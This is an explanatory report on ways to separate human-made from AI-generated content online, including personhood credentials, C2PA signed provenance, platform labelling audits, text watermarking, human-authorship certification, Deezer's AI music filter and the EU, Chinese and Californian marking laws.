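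Laws that require websites to check visitors' ages have exposed far more people to similar systems than World has. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) counts 25 US states with such laws active in January 2026. Sixteen explicitly provide for checks by "submission of government-issued identification". A visitor who only needs to prove they are over 18 may therefore also hand over their name, address and document number.

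According to the paper, this increases the risk of surveillance and data breaches and can deter adults from viewing material they are entitled to see. The US Supreme Court nonetheless upheld a Texas law of this kind by six votes to three in June 2025. It applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The case was about keeping sexual material from children, so it doesn't settle whether a state could make people prove they are human before they post an opinion, a requirement that would burden far more speech.

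Most sites use outside providers for age checks, and these providers can create a privacy risk of their own. If one company checks ages for a hundred adult sites, it may be able to see which of them a person visits, even if it tells each site only that the visitor is an adult. With this risk in mind, *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) examined 154 heavily visited adult sites in Italy, Germany, France and the UK. It recorded which outside providers each site used, which methods they offered, and whether the site or provider allowed the check to be linked to a user account. The account link matters most for privacy because it leaves a lasting record of the check.

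Lueks (2026), in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, distinguishes online age checks from offline ones that rely on the user's device or a credential. Human checks fall into much the same groups. Tinder's selfie goes to a company for examination, Face ID stays on the phone, and World ID and the European wallets rely on a credential. Lueks assesses each type for effectiveness, side effects and public acceptance, which would be a good standard for human checks too. So far platforms have mostly reported on effectiveness.

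### The privacy objection, and checks that reveal no identity

Tinder deletes the video selfies shortly after review but keeps what Match Group calls a "non-reversible, encrypted face map and face vector", a numerical description of the face. It uses this data to check new photos and find duplicate accounts. "Non-reversible" means that nobody should be able to turn the numbers back into a picture. The numbers still aren't anonymous, because Tinder uses them to recognise the same face again. Someone who stole and decrypted them might need only a photograph of a known person to find out whether that person had joined Tinder.

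The usual privacy objection to human checks is that the face scans or documents people submit could leak, and this risk grows with the number of sites that collect them. If someone submits theirs to ten companies, and each has a 1% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach that year is almost 10%.

The strongest argument for personhood credentials starts from the same facts. Platforms have a pressing reason to check users, and several already do, so the realistic alternative to a credential may be giving every site a selfie or an identity document. Adler and colleagues separate enrolment, when a person meets the issuer's requirements, from usage, when a site requests evidence of a credential. Only the issuer handles sensitive data. The ten sites receive proofs without a name or face, so the check gives them no such data to leak.

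Critics can answer that this puts a great deal of data and power in one place. A breach at an issuer that hasn't split its data might expose everyone. Cheap, easy checks may also spread to sites that don't need them. A news site has little reason to demand a selfie from every reader, but it might ask for a credential that takes one tap to show. People without a credential would then lose access to much more than a dating app.

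Being anonymous to the site also matters less if people did not freely choose to enrol. Axios reports that the investment firm VanEck is testing an Orb in its office to verify employees. A worker whose employer asks for an iris scan may find it as hard to refuse as someone who needs World's tokens.

These objections are mostly about who must use a credential and who issues it. A site can meet many of them by asking for a credential only where the number of people matters. For example, a forum could let anyone read and post but count votes only from accounts with a credential, so people who refused to enrol could still take part in the discussion.

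## Filtering by provenance: signed media, labels and lists of trusted sources

A credential can stop one person from voting fifty times for a photograph, but it doesn't show whether the photograph came from a camera. Provenance filters either use records attached to the content to try to establish its origin, or skip that check and accept only sources that someone has chosen to trust.

### One photograph, from camera to feed

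The main standard for signed records is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Camera makers, photo editors and AI companies use it.

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard. The camera runs the image through a hash function, producing a short code that would change if even one pixel changed. It adds facts such as the time and the camera model, then signs everything with a secret key. A certificate attached to the signature confirms that the key belongs to the manufacturer.

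The photographer then crops the picture, so the old code no longer matches. The editing program calculates a new one, notes the crop, keeps the camera's record and signs with the software company's key. A newspaper can add its own signature when it publishes the picture.

A reader's software can recalculate the code, check the signatures and look up the certificates on a list of trusted issuers. If everything matches, the reader knows whose keys signed the file, which edits the signers recorded and that nobody has changed it since. The reader still can't be sure the street flooded, because a camera pointed at a screen will sign a picture of an AI-generated flood. In September 2025, Nikon withdrew its signing certificates after a user got one of its cameras to sign an image it hadn't taken.

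The record often gets lost when someone uploads the picture to a social network. The network makes smaller, compressed copies that no longer match the code, and its software may drop the record altogether. The network could instead read the record on upload, show users a label and sign the new copies itself.

### How often platforms label AI posts

AI image generators can use the same kind of record to mark a picture as synthetic. A platform can then label the post automatically, or it can rely on the person posting to disclose that the picture is AI-generated, as CJID's *Can We Trust AI Labels?* describes. Automatic labels matter more against deception, since a deceiver has no reason to disclose this.

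Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested the labels in October 2025 by publishing 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%.

Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Platform | Share of AI posts labelled, March 2026 |
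|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each scored 67% because each recognised files from only two of the three toolmakers. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta, which puts its declaration in a different part of the file. Pinterest reads both parts but missed Google's files, because Google and OpenAI use different versions of the C2PA standard. Engineers can fix these incompatibilities without getting better at spotting AI images.

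These rates are probably higher than the rates for deceptive posts, because Indicator used well-known tools from companies that had promised to cooperate. A deceiver can pick a tool that adds no mark, or take a screenshot. The published counts cover only AI-generated posts, so they measure recall but not how often platforms mislabel real photographs as AI.

People can also check a file with the toolmaker's detector, if it has one. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked at 13 companies and found no dedicated public detector at seven. Among the other six, only one company's detector recognised all the test images from its own tool.

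Some of the failures came from ordinary handling of the files. The broadcasters' association EBU cites a Reuters test in which Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. The fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) found that when users uploaded more files to the same chat, Google's Gemini chatbot kept repeating its result for the first one. Google said in July that it had fixed this.

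### How a text watermark works

Any signed record attached to a file is lost when someone copies text out of it, but a watermark survives because the pattern is in the words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes the watermark in the company's Claude models, which follows a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024.

Take the sentence "The weather today was cold and…", and suppose the model gives "overcast" and "grey" a 50% chance each. A simplified version of the method has three steps:

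1. The program combines a secret key with the last few words and uses the result to give each candidate a score of 0 or 1. The scores look random to anyone without the key.
2. It draws two words using the model's own probabilities.
3. It keeps the word with the higher score, or tosses a coin if they tie.

Half the time both draws are the same word and the scores make no difference. When they differ, there is a 75% chance that at least one scores 1. Overall, the chosen word scores 1 in 62.5% of cases, compared with 50% in text written without the key. The scores change with the preceding words, so "grey" is chosen in some sentences and "overcast" in others, and neither becomes more common overall.

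To test a text, the holder of the key recalculates the scores and counts how many are 1. With 100 choices, a cut-off of 62 would wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked texts and catch about 58% of marked texts. With 400 choices, a cut-off with the same false-positive rate would catch more than 99% of marked texts. The real method runs several such contests for each word, so it needs less text, but longer texts are still easier to detect.

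Watermarks are also weaker in computer code and factual passages than in essays, because there is often less choice about the next word. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", for example, only "Mathematica" fits, so both draws give the same word and the watermark leaves no trace.

Google DeepMind gave watermarked answers to some Gemini users to test whether watermarks make AI prose worse, as some writers had feared. Those users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly from other users'. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking AI content, said quality suffers only in very short texts (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). The code therefore requires watermarks only in texts of more than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, which is longer than most dating messages.

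### What a mark proves, and what its absence proves

A watermark can show that a particular company's model probably processed a text, but not how much of the thinking or writing the model did. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that a mark may appear on human writing that Claude only proofread or translated. Proofreading usually changes too few words for the watermark to be detected, but a translation carries the full watermark because Claude chose every word.

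People can also use marks to mislead deliberately. Google's AI tools watermark the images they edit as well as those they generate. Someone who wanted to discredit the genuine flood photograph could make a trivial edit with one of these tools, then cite the watermark as evidence that the photograph was fake.

A missing mark is much weaker evidence than a detected one. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists ordinary reasons why Claude's own output may lack a detectable mark, including heavy editing, a short passage or a screenshot. The text could also come from another company's model that uses a different key, or from a freely downloadable model whose user has switched off the watermark.

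How much a missing label should reassure a reader depends on how many AI images get one. Let *b* be the share of images in a feed that are AI-generated and *r* the share of those that the platform labels. If it never labels a real photograph, then

p(AI | no label) = *b*(1 − *r*) / (*b*(1 − *r*) + 1 − *b*)

Suppose 30% of the images are AI-generated. If the platform labels a third of them, as in Indicator's first audit, 22% of the unlabelled images are still AI-generated. At LinkedIn's 67%, the share falls to 12%. These figures apply only to images whose makers don't care about the label. If someone has removed the mark on purpose, *r* is zero for their images, and a missing mark is no evidence that an image isn't AI-generated.

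Partial labelling may mislead readers, because once some AI pictures have labels, a picture without one looks more genuine. Maurice Jakesch, who ran the earlier experiments with AI-written profiles, warned after Indicator's second audit that inconsistent labels could affect trust in unexpected ways.

A search engine would also need many detectors, because each one detects only its maker's watermark. If it ran 20 companies' text detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, about 18% of human-written pages would be flagged by at least one, assuming the detectors' errors were independent. Stricter cut-offs would reduce that share but miss more AI text. Ordinary readers can't yet check text for Claude's watermark, because Anthropic offers its detector only to groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers, and to selected companies.

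### Certifying that a person wrote it

Marking human work doesn't require AI companies to cooperate. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, began licensing a "Human Authored" mark for books in 2025. Authors declare that they wrote the text themselves, apart from minor help such as spell-checking, and sign a licence to use the mark. The Guild lists the certified books in a public database.

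This scheme relies on the author's own declaration. A false declaration breaks the licence, which gives an author with a reputation to protect a reason to be honest but does little to deter a content farm that can start again under another name. A stricter scheme could require drafts and editing history, or an interview with the author about the book, but these checks take time, and a model can also produce plausible drafts.

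An AI-text detector is the cheapest form of audit, but passing one is weak evidence that a human wrote the text. The Reuters Institute reports that Pangram, one of the most accurate detectors, can miss text from base models, which are language models that haven't yet been trained to act as chatbots. AI writing may get its characteristic style partly from that later training. A certifier would do better to use a detector to choose whom to question.

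*Proof of Humanity* (Barros, 2025) proposes that phone companies certify human content, because they already know who their subscribers are. The network would tie each connection to a SIM card, attach a signed token to the traffic and use its timing to estimate whether a person or a program was sending it. Barros presents no tests of the system. Even if it worked, a subscriber could still send text written by ChatGPT, because a SIM card identifies only the subscription. Phone companies would also sell certified traffic as a premium service, so content from a hobbyist who didn't pay would look less likely to be human-made than content from a company that did.

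### Lists of sources

Readers can choose which sites to see instead of judging each page. Google lets people pick "preferred sources", which appear more often among its top news results. Kagi, a paid search engine, lets its users report sites full of AI text and lowers the ranking of those it confirms. DuckDuckGo uses blocklists to hide many AI-generated images from people who ask it to.

A blocklist doesn't stop a new spam site until somebody reports it, and the site's owner can then buy another address for a few dollars. A list of approved sources keeps the new site out from the start, but it also keeps out every good site that nobody has reviewed. User reports make either kind of list easier to maintain, but they are as open to Sybil attacks as reports of suspected bots.

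Even a strict list would let some AI text through. Keeping only the roughly 900 most-linked sites would remove nearly everything else on the web, including the dog-walking service in Louisville. About one in nine of the remaining pages would still contain AI text, according to an estimate by Visokay and colleagues.

A date cut-off is much better at keeping out AI text. Limiting a search to pages published before ChatGPT's release would exclude nearly all of it. This works for someone looking for a bread recipe but not for recent news. It also depends on accurate dates, and most pages carry no date. If many people used the cut-off, spammers could backdate their pages.

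### Deezer's filter

Deezer, a French music-streaming service, has built one of the most complete working filters. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day by October 2026, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. A year earlier, Deezer (2025) had reported just over 50,000 a day, or 34% of new tracks.

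The company labels AI-generated music and keeps it out of automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists. It also withholds royalties for streams it finds to be manipulated. In October it announced a setting, due before the end of 2026, that will let users remove AI tracks, albums and artists from their search results. In its 2025 survey, 45% of streaming users wanted such a filter.

Deezer uses its own detector to look for traces that tools such as Suno and Udio leave in the sound, so it doesn't rely on song generators to mark their output. It also controls what happens to the tracks it flags. Checking new tracks gives the detector a favourable base rate. If half of new tracks are AI-generated, the detector from the earlier example would have a precision of 98%, compared with 19% when bots were rare. With a false-positive rate of 2%, it would still mislabel about 1,800 of every 90,000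 human-made tracks, so a music service needs a much lower rate.

AI tracks make up half of new tracks on Deezer but receive only 1% to 3% of its streams, and as many as 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. (Fraudsters use bots to play their own tracks and collect royalties.) The gap between AI's share of new tracks and its share of streams doesn't show that the filter works, because streams are spread over decades of music and most new songs by people presumably get few plays too. A fair test would compare AI tracks with human tracks by unknown artists from the same week, with and without the filter.

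Some people also still get AI music despite the filter. In Deezer's latest survey, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists had no fully AI-generated music, while the company's own data showed that 57% of people had some (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). One track in a long playlist is enough to count, and users can still find and add such tracks themselves. In an earlier blind listening test with two AI songs and one real one, 97% of people failed to tell them apart.

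Labelling AI content and removing the profit from it would be harder for a search engine than for Deezer. Every song on Deezer arrives as a file that the company can scan once and label permanently, and a few generators make much of the AI music. Web pages are stored on other people's servers, can change after they are crawled and can mix human and AI writing within a paragraph. Deezer can also refuse to pay for fake streams, while a spam site may earn money from advertisers or shops that the search engine doesn't control.

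Having one gatekeeper isn't enough to make detection work. Tinder and Reddit also control everything that appears on their services, but a detector has far less to examine in a one-line message than in a three-minute song.

### Ranking signed sources higher

Search engines could rank signed pages higher. For a page at its own address, a signature would add little information, because browsers already check that the page comes from the site named in the address bar. A signature is more useful when somebody copies an article or photograph elsewhere, because it can show that a quotation attributed to a newspaper came from that newspaper.

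Signing also doesn't show who wrote a page. A content farm can sign 10,000 machine-written articles with a valid key, and it has more to gain from a higher ranking than a hobbyist does. Suppose a search engine ranks signed pages higher, and 700 human-written pages compete with 300 machine-written pages from content farms. If 10% of the human-written pages and 80% of the machine-written ones are signed, the higher ranking goes to 70 human-written pages and 240 machine-written ones. Machine-written pages would make up 77% of the signed group, compared with 30% of all the pages.

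A search engine could avoid this by rewarding a source's record instead of the signature. The signature would then only stop others from using the source's name. But new publishers have no record, and a small site may take years to earn one. Established publishers would gain the most, even though some of them use AI themselves or rent space to spammers, a practice Google's site reputation rules target.

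A blogger who writes about corruption under a pseudonym may not be able to safely put their legal name on a certificate. The standard doesn't require the photographer's or writer's name, and a blogger could build up a record by using the same pseudonymous key for a long time. Porcelli's blind-signed site addresses would let such a writer show that a person vouches for the site without revealing who. Both methods would work only if search engines accepted them, and a search engine that relied on a short list of well-known certificates would exclude these writers.

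Signatures are probably safest to use in narrow ways. A search engine could show a photograph's verified origin next to it, or rank the signed original of an article above unsigned copies, without lowering other pages just because they lack a signature.

### What the law requires

The largest change in 2026 was Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August. Companies that provide generative AI systems must mark the audio, images, video and text these systems produce so that software can detect it. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, and Jarovsky (2026) confirms in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that this grace period is over. The law firm William Fry puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

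| Place | Applies from | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | July 2019 | People who use bots to sell or to influence votes | Disclose that the account is a bot |
| China | September 2025 | AI services and platforms | Add visible labels and hidden ones in the file; platforms must check for them |
| EU | August 2026; December 2026 for marks from older systems | AI providers and those who publish AI content | Mark output, tell people when they are talking to AI, label deepfakes and some public-interest text |
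| California | August 2026 | AI providers with over 1 million users | Mark images, video and audio, and offer a public detector |

The EU broadly requires AI-generated content to be marked in a form that software can read. According to the European Commission, readers must be told only about deepfakes and published text on matters of public interest, and the text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A hair salon's AI-written home page, for example, needs no visible label. The EBU's guide therefore overstates the rule when it describes all AI-generated content in the EU as needing a label.

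The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires companies that sign it to mark images, audio and video with both a signed record and a watermark. Plain text needs only the watermark, and companies may restrict the text detector to verified experts because its results can mislead. The European Commission lists 95 signatories for the marking rules, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Midjourney and Suno are not on the list, although the legal duty to mark content applies to any provider that offers its system in the EU.

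Under the code, platforms and search engines are only "encouraged" to preserve the marks, so a social network could still drop the record on upload even if a company had marked every image correctly. In China, by contrast, platforms must look for hidden labels and warn users about content that is or may be synthetic. From 1 January 2027, California is due to require large platforms and search engines to show users any provenance data that follows a common standard, and to bar them from knowingly stripping it.

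The bot-disclosure laws leave a different gap, because they appear not to cover a scam worker who pastes in ChatGPT's replies by hand. California's law covers accounts whose posts are almost entirely automated, and only when they mislead people in order to sell something or influence a vote. The EU duty covers AI systems that interact with people directly. In this case a person runs the account, and the AI system interacts only with that person.
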